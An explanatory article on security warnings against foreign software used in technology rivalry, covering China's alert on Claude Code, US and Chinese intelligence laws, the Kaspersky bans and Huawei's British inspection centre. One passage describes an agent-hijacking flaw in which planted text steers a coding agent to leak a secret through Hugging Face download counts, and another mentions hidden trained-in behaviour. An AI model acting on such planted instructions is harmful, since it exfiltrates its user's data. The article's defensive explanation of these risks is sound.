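# Government security warnings about foreign AI software and their use in technology rivalry

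## What a security warning claims and why its motive matters

A government that distrusts a piece of foreign software can warn people against it, stop its own offices from buying it, or ban it nationwide. Officials justify such steps by pointing to flaws in the product, data it sends abroad, or its home government's power over the maker. The same steps also move customers from foreign firms to domestic ones, and can weaken a rival state's industry. State action meant to have these effects is called industrial policy. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a security measure, and a single measure can be both.

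On 8 July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), a platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, told users to remove or upgrade certain versions of Claude Code, a programming tool from the American AI company Anthropic. That same week, two committees of the US House of Representatives were questioning American companies that build on Chinese AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*. The committees had opened that inquiry in April, announcing it in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026).

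### The ladder of measures

Governments have four main instruments, which can be roughly ranked by how severely they affect the supplier. The mildest is the security advisory, an official notice that a product carries a risk, which usually includes advice and lacks legal force. A procurement ban stops public bodies from buying or using the product. A market ban stops anyone in the country from selling or offering it. A forced sale allows the product to stay if its foreign owner sells it to a buyer the government accepts, and the government usually threatens a market ban if the owner does not sell.

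A government can tighten restrictions on a product without learning anything new about it. Washington barred Kaspersky's antivirus software from federal computers in 2017 and from new sales across the American market in 2024, but the wider ban does not by itself show that the evidence grew as much as the penalty did. Governments can also apply pressure without issuing a rule. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told CNBC that he expected both Congress and the executive branch to let American companies know they should not adopt Chinese models, according to an excerpt on Slashdot, *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026). A company that yields to such informal pressure has no order to challenge in court.

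### Four risks and the evidence for each

Official warnings tend to treat four separate risks as one: the software may have security flaws, it may send data to places it doesn't disclose, a foreign government may compel its developer to cooperate, and users may become dependent on it. Each risk requires different evidence, so proving one does not prove another.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. The evidence for one can be nearly complete, covering the affected versions, the mistake in the code, what an attacker gains, and the version that fixes it. The US government published such an entry on an American product, *CVE-2025-58764* in the National Vulnerability Database. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.105 misread some commands, so an untrusted command could run without asking the user to confirm it. To exploit the flaw reliably,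 an attacker first had to get their own text into the model's input. Anyone with an affected version can try to reproduce the flaw.

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden way into or out of a system, so calling something a backdoor accuses someone of putting it there on purpose. Examining the code can reveal a hidden channel, but seldom why someone added it. Governments also often use the word more loosely than engineers do. CNBC's English version of the July alert, which Constantin quotes, uses the phrase "security back-door vulnerability", which doesn't make clear whether the ministry meant an accidental flaw or a deliberate one.

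Undisclosed data flow means that a product sends out information without telling the user. The Chinese allegation was of this type. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, the NVDB said the program could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without consent. Investigators can test such a claim by recording the traffic on a machine they control, reading the program's code and comparing both with the privacy terms. This shows what leaves the machine and where it first arrives, but not what happens to it afterwards on the company's servers. Sending data is not suspicious in itself, because a tool that relies on a remote AI model has to send it something. The finding therefore has to specify which data went out and why the user would not have expected it.

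Compulsion risk is the risk that a supplier's home government will order it to hand over data or alter its product. No laboratory test can rule this out, because a program that is safe when tested can later receive a harmful update. The relevant evidence is the home country's laws, the company's ownership, the location of its encryption keys and servers, and above all any record of past orders, which governments usually classify.

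Dependence risk is the risk that the supplier or its government will cut off a product that users rely on. Market shares, licence terms and replacement times are relevant to it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the American delivery company, told House investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee added that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Chinese users of American AI already face such restrictions. Anthropic blocks them, and those who use its tools anyway go through proxy services or virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from.

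### What home governments can compel

American warnings about Chinese products rely heavily on the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017. Under Article 7, in a rough English version of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017), "any organization or citizen shall support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". The article also imposes a duty of secrecy. Article 14 gives the intelligence agencies the power to seek this support. China Justice Observer, which publishes Chinese laws in English, translates it as a power to "require" the necessary support, while the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* uses the milder "request".

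The scope of the duty is disputed. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, or NCSC (2023), judged that China's security laws give Beijing wider legal grounds to access data that American firms hold in China and may let it compel those firms' Chinese employees to assist its intelligence services. A narrower reading relies on the words "in accordance with the law", which seem to tie the duty to powers that other statutes grant. The clause on the agencies' task could also support this reading, because it concerns intelligence about harm to China's security by foreign bodies or people working with them.

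The narrower reading gives a foreign customer only limited reassurance. Neither Article 7 nor Article 14 requires a court to approve a request. According to the Canadian analysis, the law partly codified existing practice, so Chinese officials presumably had ways to obtain help before 2017 too. Still, the statute shows only that the power exists, and showing that an agency has used it on a particular company requires other evidence.

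American agencies have comparable reach over American suppliers, though they must follow more procedures to use it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), in force from 2008, let them collect the communications of non-Americans abroad and compel US providers to help. A special court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, but not the individual targets. The providers include anyone who offers computer storage or processing to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). On its face, that description fits a company that runs AI models for customers. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

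Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. Orders and directives from before that date stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the FISA court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March. A provider can challenge a directive before the court but risks contempt if it disobeys a court order to comply. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, the date given in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the section through the annual defence bill.

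The CLOUD Act of March 2018 serves criminal investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* recounts that Microsoft had refused to disclose an email it stored in Ireland, and that Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule. Under *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, a provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores them. Investigators who want the contents of messages still need a legal basis such as a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. But an American court can reach a German firm's files even when they are on an American provider's servers in Frankfurt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Act's other part authorises agreements on access to data with foreign governments that meet conditions such as respect for the rule of law.

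A customer in a third country therefore faces governments on both sides that can compel their suppliers to cooperate. The American system has real differences, including a court, published statistics and a way for the provider to challenge orders. These protect foreign customers less than they protect Americans. For example, the warrant rule that civil liberties groups want from Congress would cover only searches for Americans' communications. Nearly every large supplier's government could order it to cooperate, so an official needs a further reason to justify treating one supplier differently, such as a record of abuse, an open conflict between the two states or the absence of any court that could refuse.

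### Hosted models, open weights and agents

What a government can extract from an AI supplier depends on what the supplier holds, which varies with how users access the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. The user's text is sent there, and the provider ordinarily has to process it in readable form, so the end-to-end encryption that stops a messaging company from reading its customers' messages offers little protection. All four risks apply to a hosted model, and the provider can also change or withdraw it overnight.

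An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, in the form of its parameters, the numbers set by training; Smalley (2026) gives a similar definition in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A company can run its copy on its own machines without sending prompts to the developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and even the two critical House committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The developer cannot switch off a copy someone already has, but it can stop publishing new versions or tighten their licences, so users still depend on it to some extent.

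Downloading a model does not remove every risk. Training may have left it with weaknesses, or with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and these remain in the downloaded file. The House committees also stressed that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Chan, of the Thornton China Center at the Brookings think tank, told CNBC that it was "ultimately impossible" to ban downloadable models because their weights are freely available online, and that an attempt could raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment. One company may offer the same model both as a download and as a hosted service, so a warning that names only the company leaves readers unsure which risks they face.

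The risks are greater still with AI agents, which act on a task by themselves, for example by reading files, running commands and browsing the web. A chatbot receives what the user types or pastes in. A coding agent with access to the command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer, can do much of what its user can do, such as open private files, read stored passwords, install programs and contact other machines. Users therefore have to trust its maker more than they would a chatbot's maker. They also have to place more trust in every web page and document the agent reads, because an attacker may have planted instructions there to make the agent work for the attacker. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

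*CVE-2026-54316* (2026), published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code. The software normally asks permission before it fetches a web address, but the affected versions automatically allowed any address on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can post AI models. An attacker could slip in text that told the agent to fetch chosen files from the attacker's own pages there. Because Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download, the agent's choice of files could encode a secret in the download counts, which the attacker could then read. A traffic recording would have shown connections to a respectable website. The leak did not require anyone at Anthropic to intend it or any government to order it.

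An AI agent has two parts that need separate inspection. Outsiders can examine the program on the user's machine, but the model that directs it may run on a server they cannot access. A foreign agent program can leak data even if its model is open-weight, and an otherwise harmless program can send everything to a hosted model.

### How much a warning is worth

Most readers of a warning cannot do this testing. They have to judge how much the warning alone should change their view of the product, and that depends on how often the issuer also warns about safe products.

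Some illustrative numbers make the point; nobody has measured the real ones. Take 100 foreign products, of which 20 carry a serious risk, so that the chance for any one of them is 20% before anyone speaks. A disinterested issuer warns about 90% of the risky products and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 18 justified warnings and 8 false alarms, and a product with a warning against it is risky in 18 cases out of 26, or about 69%. Now give the issuer a commercial stake in the foreign product's failure. It still catches 18 of the 20 risky products, but it warns about 60% of the safe ones, which adds 48 false alarms. The chance is now 18 in 66, about 27%. In general, with *f* for the share of safe products that draw a warning,

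P(risk given warning) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*).

The issuer with a stake misses no more dangers than the disinterested one, and any particular warning from it may be right. But its warnings are weak evidence, because they raise the chance that a product is risky only from 20% to 27%. The result also depends on how common risky products are. If half were risky to begin with, a warning would raise the chance to 90% when it came from the disinterested issuer and 60% when it came from the one with a stake. A warning that hurts the issuer's own side is stronger evidence. Suppose a government, out of loyalty, warns about only 60% of risky domestic products, but about just 2% of safe ones. Its warning would raise the chance from 20% to about 88%.

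Suppose the issuer publishes enough detail for independent laboratories to repeat the test, and that they confirm a real problem 95% of the time and wrongly confirm a nonexistent one 1% of the time. A confirmation would then raise the 69% probability of a real problem to 99.5%, and the 27% probability to 97%. Someone who had never heard the warning and started from 20% would reach 96%. The issuer's identity and motive would then hardly matter, provided the laboratories' mistakes are independent of the issuer's.

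This remedy works for vulnerabilities and for data flows that leave a trace on the user's machine. It works much less well for claims about compulsion and dependence, which are forecasts of what companies and states will do. An issuer can also publish true findings selectively, examining foreign products closely and sparing domestic ones with the same fault. Each finding would hold up when checked, but buyers would still be misled about which product is safer.

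### Five questions to put to any measure

1. What did the government publish, and can outsiders check it? Version numbers, code and traffic records allow a test. A reference to classified intelligence asks for trust, and the calculation above then applies in full.
2. Which of the four risks does the measure concern? Officials may prove a small vulnerability and go on to speak as if they had proved espionage.
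3. Does the remedy fit that risk? An update can repair a flaw or remove a hidden transmission, and the NVDB's advice to uninstall or upgrade suits a complaint about particular code. An update does nothing about compulsion, for which a change of owner or of hosting makes more sense. Against dependence, a second supplier may do more than a ban.
4. Who gains, and does the government treat comparable products alike? Gain alone proves little, because almost any restriction on a foreign product helps some domestic rival. It weighs more when the same behaviour in a domestic product draws no response. Sometimes the aim is in the open: the first group of recommendations in the House committees' report bears the title "Build the American Alternative".
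5. Can the supplier appeal, and is there anything it could do to have the measure lifted? A government worried about a defect can name the repair that would satisfy it. If no change to the product would help, its objection is to the supplier's nationality, which may still be a reasonable objection where compulsion is the risk.

### What trade law leaves to governments

Little in international law forces a government to answer these questions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, restricts discrimination against foreign goods, but its rule on equal treatment for imports exempts government purchases and so does not cover many procurement bans. A government can defend other bans under Article XXI, the security exception. It permits a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests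 in listed circumstances: nuclear materials, the arms trade and military supply, and war "or other emergency in international relations". A member may also withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests, which can include the evidence behind a ban. The WTO's agreement on services, which is more likely to cover a hosted AI model, has a parallel exception.

For decades governments disagreed about whether the words "which it considers" left everything to the state that invoked them. A WTO panel first ruled on the point in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail towards Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel had no authority to review a security measure, and the United States, as a third party, argued much the same. The panel rejected that argument, though Russia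 won the case. It held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and that the term covers armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state, but not ordinary political or economic disputes. If an emergency exists, the government may define its own essential interests in good faith, and its measure need only be a plausible way to protect them.

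That test does not require a state to show that a product is dangerous. A government that banned a rival's software would have to show that relations had become an emergency, and then that the ban was not an implausible response. A defence can fail on the first point. In December 2022 a WTO panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no emergency of the required gravity. The United States kept the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear a case since December 2019.

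## Kaspersky antivirus, 2017 to 2024

Antivirus software is the closest older parallel to an AI agent among the products that governments have restricted on security grounds. Kaspersky Lab, which Eugene Kaspersky founded and runs from Moscow, is one of the largest makers of antivirus software. Between 2017 and 2024, the United States removed the company's products from federal computers and then from the American market, and Germany warned the public against its antivirus software. Neither government published proof that anyone had used the software for an attack.

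A virus scanner needs powers that would be alarming in most other programs. The *Final Determination* (2024) by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives it full access to the device. The scanner also sends suspicious files to its maker for analysis, in Kaspersky's case through a cloud service called the Kaspersky Security Network, and receives new signatures, the patterns it uses to recognise malicious files. Kaspersky writes these signatures, keeps them secret and can change them daily. The Bureau therefore argued that the company could use them to search customers' machines for sensitive information and collect what it found, through what would look to the user like an ordinary update.

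A coding agent has similar powers, but to different degrees. It usually runs with its user's permissions rather than in the kernel, so it can reach less of the machine. But an agent that relies on a hosted model routinely sends out the files it is working on, while a virus scanner uploads only those it finds suspicious. Like Kaspersky's signatures, the model can change without the user noticing.

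### The reported theft of NSA files

In the autumn of 2017 the press, citing unnamed officials, reported a theft of classified files from a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The contractor had reportedly taken secret files home, where his own computer was running Kaspersky's software. Russian hackers reportedly reached the computer through that software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

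Kaspersky gave a different account that autumn. It said that in 2014 its antivirus software had detected hacking tools on a home computer in the United States and uploaded the archive containing them. An analyst found secret source code and documents marked as classified in the archive, and Eugene Kaspersky had the company's copy deleted. The company said it had not shared the files with anyone. It also said the user had switched off the antivirus to install pirated software, which infected the computer with a backdoor that others could have used.

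In both accounts, secret files left a private computer because a virus scanner was running on it, and in Kaspersky's version the scanner was working normally. The accounts differ on whether the Russian state then obtained the files through Kaspersky, and the US government has never published evidence to settle this. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, said at the time that it had "no evidence for misconduct by the company or weaknesses in its software", according to a news report reposted on MalwareTips. The BSI had no plans to warn against the products.

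### The ban on federal use

American officials had acted before the story of the theft appeared. In May 2017 Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no, according to the appeals court's ruling on the ban, *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018). On 11 July the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017).

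On 13 September the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has republished as *BOD 17-01*. The directive gave federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal, which was to begin after 90 days. It did not cover national security systems, where the department has no power to issue such orders, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

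The law required only reasonable suspicion for this order. According to the official notice from the Department of Homeland Security (2017), a directive may address "a known or reasonably suspected information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". In a public statement reported by The Moscow Times (2017), the department described the danger as Russia exploiting the products "whether acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky". That danger could exist even if the company had done nothing wrong.

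In November, Jeanette Manfra, a senior DHS official, gave Congress three reasons for the directive. She said that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks, and that all antivirus software has broad access to the computers it protects. The department could in principle have documented the first reason, because it concerned particular people. The second was a compulsion risk, and the third would apply equally to an American product.

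Congress went further than the directive. Section 1634 of the annual defence act, which the president signed in mid-December 2017, barred every part of the federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or service from 1 October 2018. The ban also covered the national security systems and embedded code that the directive had left out.

### What the American courts decided

The first of Kaspersky's two lawsuits asked the courts to cancel the directive under the law that governs how agencies make decisions, which could have led a judge to examine the department's evidence. The courts dismissed it for lack of standing because the statute now banned everything the directive did and more, so winning would not have helped the company. No court therefore ruled on whether the evidence justified the directive.

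The second suit attacked the statute as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws, and the judges assumed, without deciding, that the rule protects companies too. Kaspersky Lab (2018) argued in its complaint that the ban branded it disloyal, although DHS officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach government systems.

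The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Kaspersky on 30 November 2018. The government conceded that the statute singled the company out, so the court had to decide whether the ban was a punishment. The most important test was whether the burden was so far out of proportion to its stated purpose that the purpose looked like a pretext. The court found no such imbalance, because Russia had shown both the means and the will to attack American government systems, experts had told Congress that Russia could use Kaspersky's products with or without the company's consent, and the damage could be severe. Judge David Tatel, writing for the court, called the ban "prophylactic, not punitive" and said Congress did not have to wait for threats "to cause empirically provable consequences".

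Kaspersky had proposed less restrictive alternatives, such as a time limit, an exemption for services or a condition that it stop operating in Russia. The court said each would either protect federal computers less well or barely reduce the burden on the company. Kaspersky also asked why Congress had not passed a rule covering every security firm with servers or business in Russia. Tatel replied that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first, and that Kaspersky had named no other product as open to abuse as its own.

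The ruling is limited evidence against Kaspersky because the court did not decide whether the witnesses before Congress were right. It was deciding whether to dismiss the complaint before any trial, and it consulted the record of the hearings "not for its truth, but for its existence", to establish what Congress had heard. Tatel also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the software and that every other customer remained free to buy it.

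A simple calculation shows why a buyer can act reasonably on such thin evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that replacing a virus scanner costs an agency $1 million and that a successful attack through it would cost $1 billion. Replacement is then worthwhile as soon as the chance of an attack that it would prevent exceeds one in a thousand:

*p* > cost of replacement / cost of an attack = 1 million / 1 billion = 0.1%.

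Even a weak warning can raise suspicion above that level. But the same calculation would justify dropping almost any foreign product with a cheap and safer domestic substitute, so a security official and an official who wanted to help domestic firms would often reach the same decision. A market ban needs more justification, because the government makes the choice for millions of users who have less to lose from espionage than a federal agency does.

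### The ban on sales to everyone

The legal basis for that wider step did not exist in 2017. Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, lets the Commerce Department prohibit deals in information and communications technology and services if the supplier is under the ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction of a "foreign adversary" and the deals pose an undue or unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety. On 19 January 2021, the department published its rules for using the order. The first final determination under those rules concerned Kaspersky, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*.

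The Justice Department referred the case to Commerce on 25 August 2021, six months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Commerce demanded documents from Kaspersky in May 2022, sent it a provisional decision in October 2023 and received its written defence in January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the final determination on 14 June 2024, and it was published in the Federal Register on 24 June. From 20 July, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From 29 September, it could no longer send them updates or run its cloud network on their machines, and nobody could resell its antivirus software in the United States or build it into other products. Training, threat reports and purely informational consulting stayed legal.

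Commerce gave three grounds:

- Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction and must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. According to the department, the company did not dispute this.
- The software gives its maker access to sensitive data, and employees in Russia could exploit that access.
- The company could install malicious programs on customers' devices, or hold back the signatures that would protect chosen customers from a particular attack.

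Commerce added that Kaspersky could help Russian hackers without altering its own code. The company knows which devices run which software, and its worldwide scanning makes it one of the first to learn of new vulnerabilities. The decision did not depend on how well the product caught viruses, because even an effective antivirus program can be useful to a hostile state.

All three grounds concern what Russia could do, and the published text describes no case of Russia using Kaspersky's software against anyone. Commerce wrote that it had relied on the company's documents, public sources and unclassified information from other agencies. It put its detailed replies to Kaspersky in a confidential appendix to protect business secrets. The determination explains the cloud network and the withheld signatures much more fully than Manfra's testimony had seven years earlier, and it no longer relies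 on personal ties to Russian intelligence. The core of the argument was still Russian law combined with deep access, but the department's legal power had changed, as had relations with Russia after February 2022.

*Additions to the Entity List* (2024), published in the same issue of the Federal Register as the ban, put Kaspersky companies on a list that restricts their access to American goods and technology. Within days, the Treasury also imposed sanctions on senior executives. CISA's page on the 2017 directive attributes the sales ban to the Entity List, but the ban and the listing are separate acts under different laws.

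### The German warning

The BSI changed its position on 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, when it warned against Kaspersky's antivirus software and recommended replacing it. According to heise online's *Kaspersky*, this was the agency's first public warning about a manufacturer's entire product segment. The BSI (2022) cited the software's wide system rights and its permanent encrypted connection to the maker's servers, which customers cannot inspect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the agency had acted without proof of a concrete threat from the products.

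In its published answers to users, the BSI wrote that a Russian company might attack targets itself, the state might force it to do so, or attackers might spy on it or use it against its own customers without its knowledge. The BSI also stressed that it had not banned the software and that users should weigh their own situation. It advised companies to replace the scanner and never simply switch it off, since a machine without one could be defenceless.

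Kaspersky asked the courts to stop the warning, but the Administrative Court in Cologne refused on 1 April 2022. The court read the statute's term "security gap" broadly. It held that antivirus software meets the definition simply because of its far-reaching access rights, and that only trust in the maker makes it acceptable to use. Once that trust was in doubt, the BSI could warn without finding a flaw in the code. The Higher Administrative Court rejected the company's appeal, as B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* reports. According to B2B Cyber Security, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the case in June because Kaspersky had not exhausted its other remedies.

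The courts allowed the warning to stand, but none found that the software was actually dangerous. They ruled in emergency proceedings, in which judges make only a summary assessment. A full trial could have examined the evidence more closely, but Kaspersky had not asked for one by February 2026.

### Two readings of the BSI's files

Bayerischer Rundfunk, a public broadcaster, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* later obtained about 370 pages of the BSI's files through a freedom of information request. The agency had begun discussing Kaspersky within a week of the invasion. According to BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software*, Kaspersky then wrote to ask for the agency's backing because customers wanted to know whether they could keep the software, but the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, told colleagues not to respond. The Interior Ministry,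 which supervises the BSI, became heavily involved. On 14 March the agency sent its planned warning to two of Kaspersky's shared mailboxes and gave the company three hours to reply, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*.

Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law who studied the files for the journalists, concluded that the BSI had started from the result and then looked for arguments, although the statute that governs the agency requires it to work "on the basis of scientific and technical knowledge". Kipker thought a warning against Russian products in general would have been better than making an example of one company. Kaspersky (2022) had already said on the day of the warning that the decision rested on "political grounds" and not on a technical assessment. The company also complained that the BSI had ignored its invitations to tests and audits.

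BornCity, a German technology blog, read the same history more favourably, calling the decision sound but the three-hour deadline clumsy. It argued that laboratory tests could not show whether Kaspersky still controlled its own software while Russia was at war, so officials had to make a political judgement about how the Russian state would behave. If they had said nothing and an attack had followed, the public would have blamed them.

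The second reading is more convincing on substance, because the risk of compulsion does depend on politics, but Kipker's criticism is stronger on procedure. Kaspersky had no real chance to correct a mistake in three hours, and an agency that claims technical authority should say when its reasons are not technical. Heise online reported in 2026 that nobody had substantiated the suspicion of a political motive, despite the ministry's close involvement.

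The files are incomplete. The BSI's *Ihre Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2022) is a formal decision from August 2022 on another request for them. The agency withheld passages about intelligence operations, the security of federal systems and a third party's business secrets. Those passages may contain better evidence than the public has seen, or they may contain no evidence.

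The dispute has since shifted to how long a warning may last. A new provision of the BSI's statute requires it to remove such warnings after six months unless sufficient signs of danger remain. In *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a set of letters sent in January 2026, Kaspersky's European public affairs director, Michels, quotes minutes of a BSI leadership meeting in December 2025. According to the minutes, one participant argued that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason and that the facts had not changed. The BSI kept the warning, although Michels says the responsible division had proposed removing it.

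Michels, who writes for an interested party, also stressed that nobody had reported an incident with the software in the four years since the warning. This is weaker evidence in Kaspersky's favour than it seems, because customers might never notice quiet spying, and a government with access to foreign computers has good reason to save it for a crisis.

### What transparency can settle

Kaspersky responded to all these governments mainly with its Global Transparency Initiative, announced in 2017. It moved the processing of many foreign customers' data to Switzerland and opened centres where governments and business customers could inspect its source code, much as Britain was already doing with Huawei's. It also hired outside auditors. Michels lists a certification of how the company transfers and stores suspicious files, and an audit for the year to July 2025 that found its process for developing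 and releasing antivirus databases secure against tampering. The Spanish government's cryptology centre had approved some Kaspersky products for its "high" security level.

A code review is useful for finding vulnerabilities. It can also expose a backdoor in the version reviewed and show which kinds of data the program can send. It reveals less about which files the program will actually send, because that depends on signatures the company can change the day after the review.

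No such review can rule out compulsion by the Russian state. An audit can confirm that a single dishonest employee could not slip something into an update, but the state would give its order to the managers, who control the safeguards. As the Commerce Department noted, Kaspersky's leaders could change the company's data policies at will. Using servers in Switzerland did not solve this, because employees in Russia kept remote access to the technical systems. And if the company obeyed an order to withhold a malware signature, inspectors would find nothing suspicious in the code.

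Since 2024 Kaspersky has lobbied for a law limiting the BSI's warnings to vulnerabilities that a patch can fix, according to the company's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024). Such a law would make every warning testable, but it would also prevent the agency from warning that a government could compel a vendor to cooperate.

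Transparency does not make customers less dependent on a vendor. In October 2026, after drone attacks in Russia, Kaspersky's customer portal, password manager and virtual private network service failed for users around the world, according to WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026). The company said core protection on customers' devices kept working. A US government order had already ended updates for American customers in 2024.

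### Who gained

Rival antivirus makers gained from the restrictions, though no published figures show how much business each won. Kaspersky held perhaps 10% of the German market when the BSI issued its warning. The agency refused to recommend a specific replacement, but told consumers they could switch on the protection built into their operating system, which on most personal computers is Microsoft's. Michels put the damage to Kaspersky and its partners in the high hundreds of millions, but did not show how the company had calculated it.

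International Trade Insights reports that Kaspersky began closing its US operations on 20 July 2024. That September it transferred its American consumer customers to Pango, an American company. Many found that Kaspersky's program had removed itself and installed Pango's scanner, UltraAV, without prompting them for approval. The transfer was meant to keep them protected, but it also publicly demonstrated how completely an antivirus maker can control its customers' machines remotely.

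## Huawei network equipment and the British testing centre

Kaspersky opened its transparency centres after governments had turned against it. Years earlier, Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment, had accepted a much deeper inspection in Britain. From 2010, security-cleared staff there examined the source code (the human-readable text of the programs) for the equipment that Huawei sold to British network operators. Their overseers published the results, which makes this the best-documented attempt to settle a political suspicion by technical inspection. The inspectors found hundreds of faults, which British officials blamed on bad engineering, not on the Chinese state. Britain nevertheless banned Huawei's 5G equipment in July 2020, in response to US sanctions on the company.

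### How the centre worked

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, and Huawei funded it through a yearly budget. The centre employed 39 people at the end of 2019. All needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the British intelligence services hold. Three recruits who had already started work in 2017 failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

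The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and is unrelated to the American counterintelligence body with the same initials. The NCSC and the operators chose which products to examine, and the NCSC wanted HCSEC to examine every relevant one at least every two years. HCSEC completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019. It normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, Huawei could receive the details later than the others, as happened in 2019.

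An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. Ciaran Martin, the head of the NCSC, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was his deputy. Other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The members agreed the reports of 2018, 2019 and 2020 unanimously. Huawei's own executives therefore accepted findings that damaged the company, which makes the board's criticism more credible.

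The accounting firm Ernst & Young carried out a yearly government-funded audit of whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. It found no major concerns. In 2019 it noted that Huawei had been late in answering 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests, and that three reports on low-impact issues had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators saw them.

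### Why the builds had to match

Reviewing source code is useful only if the product is made from that code. A base station runs a binary, a machine-readable file that a program called a compiler produces from the source. A manufacturer could, deliberately or by mistake, show inspectors one set of code and ship a binary built from another. To check, inspectors compile the reviewed code themselves, with the same tools and settings, and compare the result with the file that runs in the network. Engineers call a build reproducible if the two files are identical. HCSEC used a slightly looser standard, binary equivalence, which tolerates differences that engineers can explain, such as a date that the compiler inserts. If any differences remain unexplained, inspectors cannot tell whether they are harmless or hidden additions.

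HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, partly because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide all of it. The company delivered every package again during 2017, three months ahead of the deadline, and each new package contained more code than the old one, which meant the centre had spent years reviewing incomplete code.

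Even with the full source code, Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same binary each time. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* attributes this to a disorderly build process. The machines that compiled the code still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were obsolete and could produce different output from the same input. Some components with identical version numbers had significantly different contents.

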